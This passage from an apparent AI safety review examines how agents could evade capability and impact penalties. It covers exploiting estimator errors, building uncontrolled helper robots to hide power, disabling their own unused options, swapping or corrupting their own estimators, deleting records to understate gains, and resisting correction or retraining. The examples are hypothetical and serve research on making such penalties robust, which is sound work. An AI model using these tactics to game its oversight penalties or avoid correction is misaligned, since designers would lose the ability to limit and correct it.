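MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when they face the same kind of choice repeatedly. The tenfold limit applies to each choice, so over three choices the combined limit can grow to a thousandfold. Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted distribution would come from, and point out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep this rule when it improves itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses limits of this general kind on optimisation and says they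 would probably reduce performance too much to be worth using.

### Empowerment and the sampling limit

Some measures of ability are hard to estimate even without selection. Empowerment, for example, is how much information an agent's actions can carry about later states. An agent that can set 100 independent switches, and whose settings last, can produce 2¹⁰⁰ distinguishable results, so its empowerment is 100 bits.

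The statistical name for this kind of information is mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, studied methods that give a lower bound on it from N samples. They considered bounds that hold with at least 99% probability whatever the underlying distribution. They proved that, for N of at least 50, any such bound will, with at least 96% probability, be no higher than

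2 ln N + 5

The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If one of the distributions is fully known, a related limit is ln N.

The proof relies on the fact that a sample may not distinguish a large number of possible results from a far larger one. Suppose the agent sets its 100 switches at random 1,000 times and never sees the same result twice. It would probably see no repeats even if the number of possible results were only a modest multiple of 1,000². A lower bound that must hold for both numbers cannot be much higher than the logarithm of the smaller one.

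The limit is about 27 bits with 1,000 trials and 47 with a million. Guaranteeing the full 100 bits would take about 90 trillion trials. If an upgrade gave the agent another 100 switches, its guaranteed empowerment after 1,000 trials would probably still be no more than 27 bits, so a penalty on the guaranteed figure could miss the gain entirely.

An upper bound on the gain has the opposite problem. The designers would calculate it by subtracting a lower bound on empowerment without the action from an upper bound on empowerment after the action. For an agent with 100 switches, that difference would usually be at least 73 bits even if the action changed nothing.

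Assumptions can remove the limit. If the agent knows its switches work independently, it can test them one at a time. McAllester and Stratos also tried an estimator that fits models to the data but has no guarantee. In a test where the true value was 106.3 nats, it gave 104.2, using batches of 128 samples over 3,000 training steps. The other methods they tried gave between 4.9 and 62. But an estimate without a guarantee can be too high or too low, so an agent that searches for low estimates can again benefit from the estimator's errors.

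### Experiments with learned penalties

The SafeLife experiments in 2020 gave early evidence of how an agent behaves when it must learn its penalty. Turner and colleagues compressed each game screen into 1 to 64 numbers and built the auxiliary goal from them. Goals built from more numbers were harder to learn and, in most settings, were associated with more side effects. The researchers presumed the agent's estimates for these goals were poor. Agents still caused fewer side effects with every version of the penalty than with no penalty.

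Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, although in the earlier gridworlds more goals had meant fewer side effects. Turner and his co-authors could not explain the difference. They did not compare the learned estimates with true values, so their results cannot separate the optimizer's curse from other kinds of error. The curse could still have occurred, because the agent trained for 3.9 million steps against a frozen estimator and could exploit any mistake in it throughout.

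Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured the bias directly for a different quantity. Their simulated robots had to earn reward while keeping a measure of unsafe behaviour below a limit. The researchers compared the learned estimates of this measure with averages over 1,000 episodes. In two standard methods, the estimates were consistently too low during training, and the paper attributes many of the robots' violations of the limit to this.

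Adding a constant to the cost, a crude form of upper bound, worked poorly. The robots earned less reward, and they broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. The method that worked best added cost only near states that had already proved unsafe and adjusted the amount using observed results. It relies on a robot meeting a danger, remembering it and trying again, which an agent may be unable to do with a permanent upgrade.

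## How restricting its own later actions lowers an agent's measured ability

An agent can lower its measured ability by restricting its own later actions, even if the estimator is perfectly accurate. Attainable value is a maximum over everything the agent could do next, so removing options can lower it. If the agent removes only options it has no use for, its measured ability falls while its real prospects stay the same. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made this point in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), which deals mainly with attainable utility preservation.

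### A robot that blocks its own path

In one of Armstrong's examples, a robot moves around a grid and earns a reward for stepping on a blue button eight moves away. The designers also penalise any change in the robot's ability to reach a red button seven moves away. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the red button is worth 0.9⁷, or 0.48, from seven moves away and 0.73 from three.

The short route to the blue button passes within three moves of the red button, so the robot receives a penalty for coming closer to the red button and another for moving away. A 46-move detour stays at least seven moves from the red button but goes as far as 30 moves away, and the robot receives a penalty for that change too. The robot can also disable its own ability to move south for 31 turns, which means it needs 34 turns to reach the red button, because that button lies to the south. It receives one penalty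 for this loss and then takes the short route without further penalty.

If the blue button is worth 2 points before discounting and λ is 1, the scores are:

| Plan | Task reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Detour | 0.02 | 0.87 | −0.86 |
| Disable south, then short route | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

The robot never intended to press the red button, so disabling south changes its penalty but not its walk. If the designers penalised only gains, disabling south would incur no penalty, and the plan would score 0.86, against 0.61 for the short route alone. Overman and Bayati support penalising losses as well, partly because this helps avoid incentives to manipulate particular capabilities. Here, penalising losses reduces the benefit of disabling south, but the robot still scores higher by doing it.

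### The helper

Armstrong's main example adds a second robot. The agent again wants someone to press a blue button, and it starts eight moves from a red one. This time the designers penalise it only for becoming more able to get the red button pressed than it would have been had it never acted. A short corridor would take about nine moves but runs close to the red button. To avoid the penalty, the agent must stay at least eight moves from that button, so it has to take a winding corridor of 28 moves.

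Parts for a second robot lie next to the agent. It proceeds as follows:

1. It assembles the helper without legs, so that the helper can't yet go anywhere.
2. It gives the helper a program it can't later change. The helper stays still unless it sees that the agent is not heading for the red button. It then goes to the blue button, and it never presses the red one.
3. It attaches the legs and does nothing from then on.
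4. The helper walks down the short corridor and presses the blue button.

The penalty depends on how soon the agent could get the red button pressed if it pursued nothing else. In that imagined case the helper stays still, so the agent has to walk the eight moves itself. Its measured ability is therefore the same as before it built the helper, even when the helper is standing next to the red button:

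| Situation | Agent's measured ability | Ability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| No helper | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Helper one move from the red button | 0.9⁸ = 0.43 | 0.9¹ = 0.90 |

The last column shows what the two robots could do if both wanted the red button pressed. If building the helper takes five turns, the blue button is worth 0.9¹⁴, or 0.23, compared with 0.05 when reached by the winding corridor. The plan is worthwhile if building takes fewer than 19 turns.

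The trick works only if the agent gives up control of the helper. If the helper obeyed a shout of "go south", the agent could have the red button pressed almost at once, and its measured ability would rise to about 0.9. The trick also fails if the helper itself has to press the red button. If the only route crossed the button, the agent could get it pressed by waiting, so its measured ability would rise as the helper approached. The penalty therefore no longer limits the pair's power, although it still restricts what they do with it.

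A comparison with one step of inaction can be weaker still. Once the helper exists, the agent does nothing, which this comparison never penalizes. If the penalty covers effects only one turn ahead, a helper that waits two turns before moving can do anything, including pressing the red button. The published method simulates further steps of inaction, which restores the limit on what the helper does but not on what it could do.

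Penalties for losing ability are harder to evade. In another of Armstrong's grids, the agent has to give the helper its own legs. It then can't reach the red button itself, so it is penalised for the loss unless the helper still follows the agent's orders. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, summarise the general result that building a helper can get round a rule against gaining ability, which capability penalties rely on, but not a rule against losing it.

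An absolute penalty, which covers both gains and losses in measured ability, is harder to avoid, but it can still be avoided. The helper can remain obedient but always stay far enough away to need eight turns to reach the red button. Armstrong compares this to someone who keeps little cash but carries a bank card.

### Measuring ability at the agent's own goal

The red button is an auxiliary goal, which the agent isn't trying to achieve. In his 2020 version of the penalty, Turner responded by measuring the agent's ability at its own task. He had in mind a similar trick, in which an agent builds a machine that monitors it and restrains it whenever it pursues the auxiliary goal.

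With its own goal as the measure, holding itself back would defeat the agent's purpose. Its penalised score is its task reward minus a charge that is never negative, so in every situation

best attainable penalised score ≤ attainable value for the task

Capping the attainable value for the task therefore also caps what the agent can gain by its own standards. A helper that sorts 40 parcels for the parcel-sorting agent raises the agent's attainable value just as the conveyors would, because the reward counts parcels regardless of who sorts them. The helper could hide this gain only if it stopped sorting.

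The argument is sound if something keeps attainable value low. The penalty compares each action only with pausing for one step, and Armstrong's next example relies on this.

### Building the helper in N or N + 1 turns

In Armstrong's counterexample, which Turner included in an appendix, the agent builds a helper, which takes N turns. If the agent finishes in N turns, the helper holds the agent still for one turn and then pursues the task. If the agent finishes in N + 1 turns, the helper starts the task immediately. The helper therefore starts the task at the same time whether or not the agent pauses once during construction. Turner credits a forum user named Ofer with first noticing the problem.

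Suppose an agent has ten days to get parcels sorted but can't sort them itself. It can build a machine that sorts 40 a day. On day one it writes the machine's program, which it can't change later, and on days two and three it assembles the machine.

| Machine's program | Does the agent pause for a day? | Sorting starts | Parcels sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start when finished | No | Day 4 | 280 |
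| Start when finished | Yes | Day 5 | 240 |
| Wait a day if finished on time | No | Day 5 | 240 |
| Wait a day if finished on time | Yes | Day 5 | 240 |

With the ordinary program, each day of work leaves the agent able to get 40 more parcels sorted than a pause would. If each day's penalty is λ times this difference, the plan scores 280 − 120λ over three days. With the waiting program, the difference is zero on all three days, even day one, because an agent that did nothing that day could still write the ordinary program on day two and get 240 parcels sorted. The waiting program therefore raises the number of parcels sorted from 0 to 240 without any penalty. It scores 240, which beats the ordinary program once λ exceeds 1/3.

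Turner's 2020 formula also divides the difference by what the agent would lose by pausing. Once the agent has written the waiting program, it loses nothing by pausing, so the formula divides by zero. In that case, Turner has the agent do nothing, which would interrupt the construction on day two. This blocks the trick when working and pausing are exactly equal in value, but Armstrong assumes only that building the helper is close to the best plan. Turner broadly agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to restrict its later actions can redefine attainable value.

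### Checking that each action advances the task

In 2018, Turner proposed a further safeguard, intent verification. An agent that is really working on its task should take only actions that make the task more achievable than doing nothing would. Any other action receives a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the total value of the task in the 2018 version.

This check stops the waiting machine. Working on it and pausing both lead to 240 parcels, so no day of work advances the task. The check also stops the robot that disables its ability to move south, provided that disabling it is a separate action.

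The agent can respond by leaving a small margin. Suppose it programs the machine to sort one parcel and then wait if it is finished on time, which brings the total to 241. Each day of work then advances the task by one parcel and passes the check. If the penalty is λ times the plain difference, it comes to 3λ for the whole job, compared with 120λ for the ordinary machine.

Dividing by the number of parcels a pause would lose removes most of this advantage. On days two and three, a pause would lose one parcel and work gains one parcel, so the penalty is the full λ each day. The total is about 2λ, compared with 3λ for the ordinary machine. In this example, the check and the scaled penalty therefore work much better together than either alone, though a cleverer program might still get past both.

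Turner saw that the check depends on how finely the designers divide the agent's behaviour into actions. If "go to the store and buy food" counts as one action, it can include steps that serve only to reduce the penalty. A robot might also fit faster wheels that can't turn south, and the whole action would pass the check because the faster wheels advance the task.

For such cases, Turner suggested allowing only actions that an unpenalised agent would choose or come close to choosing. This would rule out the waiting program on day one, because the ordinary program gets 40 more parcels sorted. But it could also rule out the modest behaviour that the penalty is supposed to encourage. An unpenalised parcel-sorting agent would take the conveyors, so under a strict version of the rule, the penalised agent could only take them or do nothing.

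### Promises and safety locks

Many restrictions on later actions are useful. A person who promises to deliver a parcel on Friday gives up the freedom to do something else that day, but the promise lets other people make plans. A factory robot with a speed limiter can't hurt anyone by moving too fast. Designers would want an agent to accept restrictions like these, even though they lower its attainable value.

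One possible test is whether the restriction removes something the agent might have done, though this misses some useful restrictions. A promise often passes the test, while the robot that disabled its southward movement fails because it wouldn't have gone south anyway. A speed limiter on a robot that already moves slowly also fails, yet it protects people if the robot malfunctions. Self-restriction can also be a good response to a penalty, since designers may want an agent that gets better at sorting parcels by giving up unrelated abilities.

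A more useful test is whether the agent has actually lost the dangerous ability. If a supervisor holds the only key to the speed limiter, the robot can't later decide to restore its speed. The robot that disables south gets the ability back after 31 turns. In the helper example the ability never goes away, because a second robot stands beside the red button and only its program keeps it from pressing the button.

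Attainable value can't make these distinctions by itself, because it depends on what the agent can achieve with its remaining options, not on why the others disappeared or who else still has them. Designers could measure the combined ability of the agent and its helpers, but they would first have to define a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could serve the same purpose as a robot. Momentum stops the boulder from turning south and a program stops the robot, so it is hard to say why only the robot "could have" turned.

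To deal with helpers, Nayebi directly requires that any sub-agents or successors an agent builds also obey shutdown commands, a requirement taken from work in 2015. Nayebi's bound on the probability of a safety failure extends to agents that create other agents. Such a requirement would cover Armstrong's second robot, but designers would still need to decide whether it covers a simple machine or a boulder.

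Another approach is to measure what happens in the world instead of what the agent could do. Naiff and Goel describe an earlier proposal by Armstrong that would track billions of features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and penalise the agent when they differ from what they would have been without it. The agent gains no advantage by restricting its own options, because unused options don't count. But the measure doesn't detect a growing ability until the agent or its helper uses it, or until gaining it disturbs one of the features.

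### Treating the agent as part of its environment

A commenter on Turner's 2020 proposal suggested that the problem comes from treating the agent as separate from its environment, as the standard model that Demski and Garrabrant describe does. The agent's set of possible actions is normally fixed. According to the commenter, deciding to use a trick like Armstrong's should count as a vast increase in the agent's ability at its task, but the penalty doesn't count it because the change happens inside the agent.

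Designers can instead describe the restriction as part of the environment. The robot keeps its "south" action but enters a state in which that action does nothing. Armstrong considered this change and found that it makes the agent consistent only formally. The agent no longer alters its own set of actions, but it has the same reason to enter the state, because its measured ability is lower there.

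A better model would also have to define what counts as part of the agent. Armstrong's most extreme example is an agent sealed in a box inside its own helper. The helper has promised to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never gives any orders. The original penalty applies only to the agent in the box, but the helper is in effect the same agent under weaker restrictions. Turner found the commenter's diagnosis plausible, so he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution, though he said he hadn't yet thought hard about how to solve it.

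## When an action changes the estimator

An agent that retrains itself or rewrites its own program may also change its estimator. The old and new estimators can then give different estimates of the agent's capability both before and after the change, so the size of a capability penalty depends on which estimator the designers use.

### One upgrade, three possible charges

Suppose the parcel-sorting agent can upgrade its planning software, which includes the estimator. The old and new estimators give these figures for the number of parcels the agent would sort:

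| | Without the upgrade | With the upgrade | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimator | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| New estimator | 60 | 80 | 20 |

If the old estimator scores the old agent and the new estimator scores the new agent, the gain is 80 − 50 = 30. At λ = 1, the penalty for the same upgrade is therefore 5, 20 or 30.

The penalty of 30 is the hardest to defend, because it counts the change in estimator as well as the change in ability. Of the 30 points, 10 come from the new estimator rating the old agent higher. The agent would receive that 10-point penalty even if the upgrade only replaced the estimator. The error can also go the other way. If the new estimator gave 20 without the upgrade and 40 with it, this method would give 40 − 50 = −10, and a penalty on increases would be zero, even though each estimator, used alone, rates the agent higher with the upgrade.

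The charge of 5 uses the same standard for both situations, and the agent can calculate it before acting. But the old estimator tends to underrate reasoners better than itself. If the new estimator is right, the charge is 15 too low.

The charge of 20 also applies a single standard, perhaps one based on better information. But the new estimator doesn't exist until the agent has taken the upgrade, so the agent would have to predict that estimator's figures. By choosing an upgrade, the agent would also choose the estimator used to measure its gain. Among equally useful upgrades, its best choice would be the one whose estimator gives the smallest figure for the gain, and that figure is zero if the estimator rates every situation the same.

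Attainable utility preservation computes both terms of its penalty from the agent's current estimates, as in the example with the penalty of 5. In one version that Turner and colleagues tested, the agent learned these estimates while it learned the task, so the penalty for the same move could change during training. But no move replaced the agent's learning method, so the question of which estimator to use never arose.

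People face a similar problem when they rate their own skills before and after a course. *Five ways to get a grip on grouped self-assessments of competence* warns that training may change the standard people use to judge themselves, an effect called response shift. A common remedy is the then-test, in which people rate their earlier selves again after the course. The difference between the two ratings of the earlier self measures the response shift, which is 10 in the parcel case. *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* reports larger benefits after this correction, whereas in the parcel case the correction reduces the gain from 30 to 20. The then-test relies on people judging their past accurately, and *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* argues that it replaces one set of biases with another.

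A computer can keep an exact copy of its earlier state. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) suggests rescoring saved copies of a system under identical conditions with different versions of its evaluator, to measure how far the evaluator has drifted. It also suggests comparing successive systems under one fixed evaluator, but warns that a fixed evaluator may miss new kinds of failure. A fixed estimator could likewise miss new kinds of ability.

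### Judging the future by present or future values

Rescoring works only after the upgrade. When the agent is still deciding, it has to plan by one standard or another. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied this choice for an agent's goals. At each step, their agent acts on the world and may also rewrite its policy or its utility function, which gives each step a score between 0 and 1. They compare three kinds of agent:

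- A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts what its rewritten self would do.

In simplified form, the value of an action is:

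hedonistic: E[next utility function's score + γ × later value under the present policy]

ignorant: E[present utility function's score + γ × later value under the present policy]

realistic: E[present utility function's score + γ × later value under the next policy]

In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. With γ = 0.9, the most it can score is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose playing well is worth 5, and an agent that no longer cares about winning would score 0 by its original utility function. The hedonistic agent compares 5 with 10 and uses the bug. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep playing well either way, so it expects 5 in both cases and might use the bug by accident. The realistic agent compares 5 with 0 and leaves its utility function alone.

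Everitt and colleagues prove that these patterns hold generally. A hedonistic agent can always do best by its own measure if it sets its utility to the maximum. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy that maximum, and people may find it hard to stop the agent. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy adopts only policies that are optimal by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches.

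If the designers of a realistic agent make a mistake in its utility function, the agent will resist correction. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove its habit of exploring, because exploration usually lowers its expected score.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in this theory. A policy is a rule that takes the agent's whole history into account, so an agent can respond differently after more experience and still follow the same policy.

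### From goals to ability estimates

The 2016 theorems do not cover capability penalties, so extending them to estimators is an analogy, not a proved result. The basis for the analogy is that the estimator is part of the penalised objective, so an agent that replaces it changes which actions score well.

In the earlier conveyor example, sorting by hand scores 20 at λ = 1, while taking the conveyors scores 40 − 30 = 10. Suppose that before starting, the agent can install an estimator that always reports a gain of 0. Installing it takes no time and incurs no charge. The agent would then take the conveyors.

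| Agent | Score if it keeps the estimator | Score if it replaces the estimator | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 20 | 40 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 20 | 20 | Either |
| Realistic | 20 | 10 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent expects to sort 40 parcels without a penalty. The ignorant agent expects to sort by hand whichever estimator it has. The realistic agent foresees that it would take the conveyors and applies the present estimator's penalty of 30, so it keeps that estimator. This suggests that a capability penalty should use the present estimator and that the agent should foresee how changing the estimator would affect its behaviour. The next section covers other motives to corrupt the estimator.

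The analogy is weakest where the estimator is wrong. A utility function defines what the agent wants, so it can't be mistaken by the agent's own standard. But an estimator is meant to be accurate, and an agent that preserves it also preserves its errors. If the first upgrade really adds 20 parcels, a realistic agent that keeps its old estimator will continue to penalize itself by only 5 for similar upgrades.

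The theorem for realistic agents also assumes that utility depends only on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not on how it changes itself. A penalty on actual ability breaks this assumption, because it lowers the agent's utility when the agent becomes a better reasoner. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage in not having to punish self-modification, since some changes are useful, such as one that saves computing time without affecting behaviour.

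An agent can also misjudge its abilities out of ignorance. If it assumes its present policy will stay in control, it can't foresee any benefit from a better planner, so it estimates the gain as zero although the gain is real. It then has no reason to seek a better planner, but it incurs no penalty if one comes with some other change.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) discusses agents that might feed false information to their own reward function, for example by taping a picture to a camera. One remedy is a belief-based reward, which depends on what the agent believes about the world instead of on its raw observations. A belief-based penalty likewise depends on the agent's beliefs about its ability.

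Two predictive models can encode the same belief differently. In the paper's example, an agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model records this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If retraining replaces one model with the other, a fixed reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed. Similarly, if a retrained estimator recorded ability in dozens of parcels instead of single parcels, a penalty with a fixed rate per unit would shrink to a twelfth of its size.

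An agent's plans at different times may therefore conflict, which Everitt and colleagues call time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent accounts for future changes to its predictive model when it plans. It may want to preserve the model, because a later self with a different model could pursue what the present agent regards as the wrong goal. It could also keep its goal by adjusting the reward function to fit each new model. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model would choose all its later actions, so it does not aim to preserve or change the model.

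They reach these conclusions with diagrams of cause and effect. If no chain of arrows runs from an action through the later model to the reward, the agent can't gain by changing the model. If there is such a chain, the agent might gain, but the diagram doesn't show that it will, so they conclude only that a TI-considering agent "may" want to preserve its model.

Both conclusions assume that the reward function is fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect an agent's workings, the agent might change those workings to convince them that it will cooperate. The TI-ignoring agent must also assume that its later selves will not treat changes in the model as evidence about the world. The reward encourages the intended task only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's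 observations sometimes reveal whether it is making progress.

The two designs behave differently in a related gridworld where the reward function can change. The agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. If the agent walks past its user, the user corrects the reward function. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and collects rocks, while the TI-ignoring agent walks past the user and then collects diamonds.

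An agent under a capability penalty ought to learn better estimates, but neither design is fully suited to this. A TI-considering agent may resist retraining because it expects a later self with different estimates to choose badly. A TI-ignoring agent accepts retraining, but it doesn't protect its estimator from damage or try to improve it. Like the ignorant agent, it may also fail to foresee how a better planner would change its behaviour.

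Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can account for changes to one component while ignoring changes to another. Designers might therefore build an agent that accounts for changes to its planner but ignores changes to its estimator. This requires the planner and estimator to be separate, which they may not be in a single neural network.

Another possibility is uninfluenceable learning, in which the agent's actions can't affect the expected result of the learning process. In one version, the agent uses the reward function it would have had if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For a capability penalty, the agent could use the estimator that normal training would have produced if it had done nothing. It could then plan for better estimates but couldn't steer them downwards. It might still have a strong enough incentive to get information by harmful means, such as forcefully interrogating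 its user. The method can also require a lot of computation.

### Testing a frozen estimator

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built agents that judge changes to themselves by their current values. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, the agent trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without. A frozen version of its current estimator scores both copies, and the agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as high as the other.

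The researchers used four gridworlds and three simulated robots, each with a fault that an agent could exploit. In one test, the agent is supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points each time the agent presses it, which creates an incentive to push the box down. Agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true goal, while ordinary agents exploited the faults.

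If the frozen estimator is always within ε of the truth, a change that the agent accepts can lower its true score by at most 2ε. The real error is probably smaller, because the same estimator scores both copies and some of its mistakes cancel out. But a capability penalty depends on the size of the gain, which is harder to estimate than which of two futures is better. If both of the old estimator's figures in the parcel case are within 10 of the truth, the true gain could be anything from −15 to 25.

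The agents also had to look far enough ahead. A version that compared its policy before and after each training step did not reliably prevent exploitation. By the time its behaviour changed, its estimator had already learned to value the exploit. A capability penalty could fail in the same way if an agent changed itself in many small steps and its estimator changed too.

The method needs a sound initial estimator. In the box-pushing test, agents that were not first trained on exploitation-free examples did no better than ordinary agents. In every run, 300 steps of this training were enough. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a poor initial estimator can entrench bad preferences.

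### Learning from past values

Instead of trying to calculate what it would do with greater resources, an agent could learn from its own record how its results depend on its resources. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, proposes this method:

1. The agent looks back at each earlier step and calculates how much utility followed.
2. It adds these values to its record of actions and observations.
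3. It finds the most probable program that explains the whole record, giving shorter programs more weight.
4. It uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action and picks the highest.

The value of an earlier step i, seen from the present step t, is

(uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γᵗ⁻ⁱuₜ) / (1 − γᵗ⁻ⁱ⁺¹)

where u is the utility at each step. The denominator puts short and long stretches of the record on the same scale.

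If extra memory has led to better results before, the learned program can predict that more memory will help again. Hibbard gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings rise with search depth in a roughly known way, so one can predict an improved program's rating before building it. The agent can also learn from improvements it has seen in other agents. Because its record contains results it actually obtained, the method estimates actual ability, though only by extrapolating from past improvements.

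Hibbard also met a problem close to the three-way parcel case. In the full proposal, utility comes from a model of human values, so the agent might alter people to make them easier to please. To detect this, the agent scores the same stretch of history by the values people held before an action and by the values they hold later:

shift = score by later values − score by earlier values

Under the strictest rule, the action gets a value of 0 if the shift is ever positive. A looser rule uses only the average shift. Designers of a capability penalty would check for negative shifts instead, since the agent benefits when estimates of its gains fall. In the parcel case the estimated gain rises from 5 to 20, so the upgrade would pass this check. But a rule against every fall would also block corrections to estimates that had been too high.

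Hibbard considered a simpler scheme in which the agent judges all its options by human values at one date, and its program moves that date forward over time. The agent might remove the instruction that updates the date, because updating it conflicts with the values the agent is maximising. Designers who freeze an estimator and replace it on a schedule could face the same problem.

### Which errors grow

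The 2016 theorem for realistic agents assumes perfect choices. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when an agent makes slightly inferior choices, or has a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or a discount factor that is too low. In the worst case, only the loss from inferior choices grows as the agent modifies itself.

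If the agent's initial choice is within ε of the best, its expected loss of future value at step t can reach roughly

min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

This happens because the agent discounts later losses. A self-change that causes a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t looks like a loss of only ε at the start. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit on the loss is 0.1 at the first step and about 1 at step 23. By step 45 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have earned.

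The limits on losses from the other errors don't depend on the step. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2, and an error of 0.01 in the agent's probabilities causes a loss of at most about 1.65. An agent that otherwise chooses perfectly never makes a change it expects to be worse, and its knowledge is nearly correct, so its performance doesn't gradually decline.

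This result may not extend to wrong ability estimates, although they are a kind of false belief. Tětek and colleagues assume that the error in the agent's beliefs stays within a fixed limit in every situation, but an estimator may be least accurate for upgrades unlike any before. Their result also concerns the agent's beliefs about its environment, not about its own reasoning. The figures for inferior choices are worst cases, for an agent that can rewrite itself at will and that nobody corrects, so a typical agent could do much better.

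### Changes that damage later learning

An agent can also change itself in ways that make it worse at learning from evidence. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies agents that enlarge the set of rules they can learn. The paper measures the set's size by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

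For example, an estimator might sort upgrades into large and small gains according to whether a polynomial in the upgrade's cost is positive. With polynomials of degree d, the VC dimension is d + 1. An estimator of degree 9 can therefore fit any labelling of ten past upgrades with different costs, even one chosen by coin toss, so a perfect record on those ten would not be evidence that it will classify an eleventh correctly.

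Wang and colleagues prove that an agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from limited data only if the set of all rules it could come to use has a fixed limit on its VC dimension. Without that limit, each enlargement of the set can look worthwhile because the larger set fits the existing data at least as well, but together the enlargements destroy the guarantee. This is a worst-case result, and large neural networks often learn much better than such theory predicts.

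Their remedy, Two-Gate, accepts a self-change only if it reduces errors on separate data by a set margin and the new rules belong to a limited family that the designers fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least a chosen amount, τ. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best possible rate is 10% and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most ten changes.

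The agent may have a reason to weaken these tests, so someone has to protect them too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. The guarantee also assumes that all the data come independently from one unchanging source. An agent that changes its own abilities will rarely have such data about its gains. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to human feedback, which is also limited data. An agent that has changed itself without restraint might no longer learn what a correction is meant to teach.

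Even a fixed test can mislead over several rounds. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that a series of self-changes can each raise an agent's score on a timed test while lowering the number of tasks it could solve with unlimited time. For example:

| Version | Tasks solved within the time limit | Tasks solved eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 10 |
| After one change | 3 | 8 |
| After two changes | 4 | 6 |

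This can happen without cheating, and a longer time limit can reveal the decline. A capability penalty would work less well in the reverse case, in which an agent becomes slower but can solve more tasks. The agent's timed score would fall, so it would incur no penalty for the extra ability.

Designers can update an evaluator while limiting how it changes. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) discusses agents that edit their own tests, and supports keeping those tests separate from the check that selects a successor. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the standard for evaluators only between periods. Some test items, called anchors, never change. The evaluators can drift if the anchors are poor, and even good anchors tie the evaluators to the judgements built into those items.

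If designers update the estimator periodically, they could deduct 5 points for the parcel-sorting agent's upgrade now and the remaining 15 when the new estimator comes into use. But an agent that foresaw the second deduction would have a reason to prevent the update.

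## Why an agent might misjudge its own gains

An agent penalized for gaining capability can have a reason to believe that its gains are small. Its estimates are then motivated self-assessments, biased in one direction because they have consequences for the agent. Selection among noisy estimates also lowers the penalty. More accurate estimates would fix that problem, but an agent with a motive to underestimate its gains may avoid getting them.

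### The argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The charge depends on the gain the agent believes it has made.
2. The agent can influence that belief.
3. The agent keeps the benefit of the real gain, whatever it believes.

If all three hold, the agent does best by taking the gain and lowering its belief about it. In the conveyor example at λ = 1, the agent scores 20 by sorting by hand and 40 − 30 = 10 by taking the conveyors. Suppose the designers compute the charge on the first evening, from what the agent then believes. The agent spends the day getting control of the conveyors, then deletes every record of how fast they run, so it believes they will add only 5 parcels. The next day it sorts 40 parcels, is charged 5, and scores 35.

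The order matters because if the agent deleted the records first, it would expect 15 parcels from the conveyors, minus a charge of 5, and would sort by hand instead.

### Judging a plan by present beliefs

Whether an agent would choose this plan depends on which beliefs it uses to score the plan. The realistic agent in the previous section had no reason to replace its estimator, because it judged the future by its present standard. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) called agents that score plans this way observation-utility maximisers. Demski and Garrabrant contrast them with ordinary reinforcement learners, which benefit from taking control of whatever supplies their rewards.

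The parcel-sorting agent still knows the conveyors' speed on the first morning, when it compares its plans:

| Plan | Parcels | Score using the morning's belief | Score using the evening's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by hand | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Take the conveyors | 40 | 10 | 10 |
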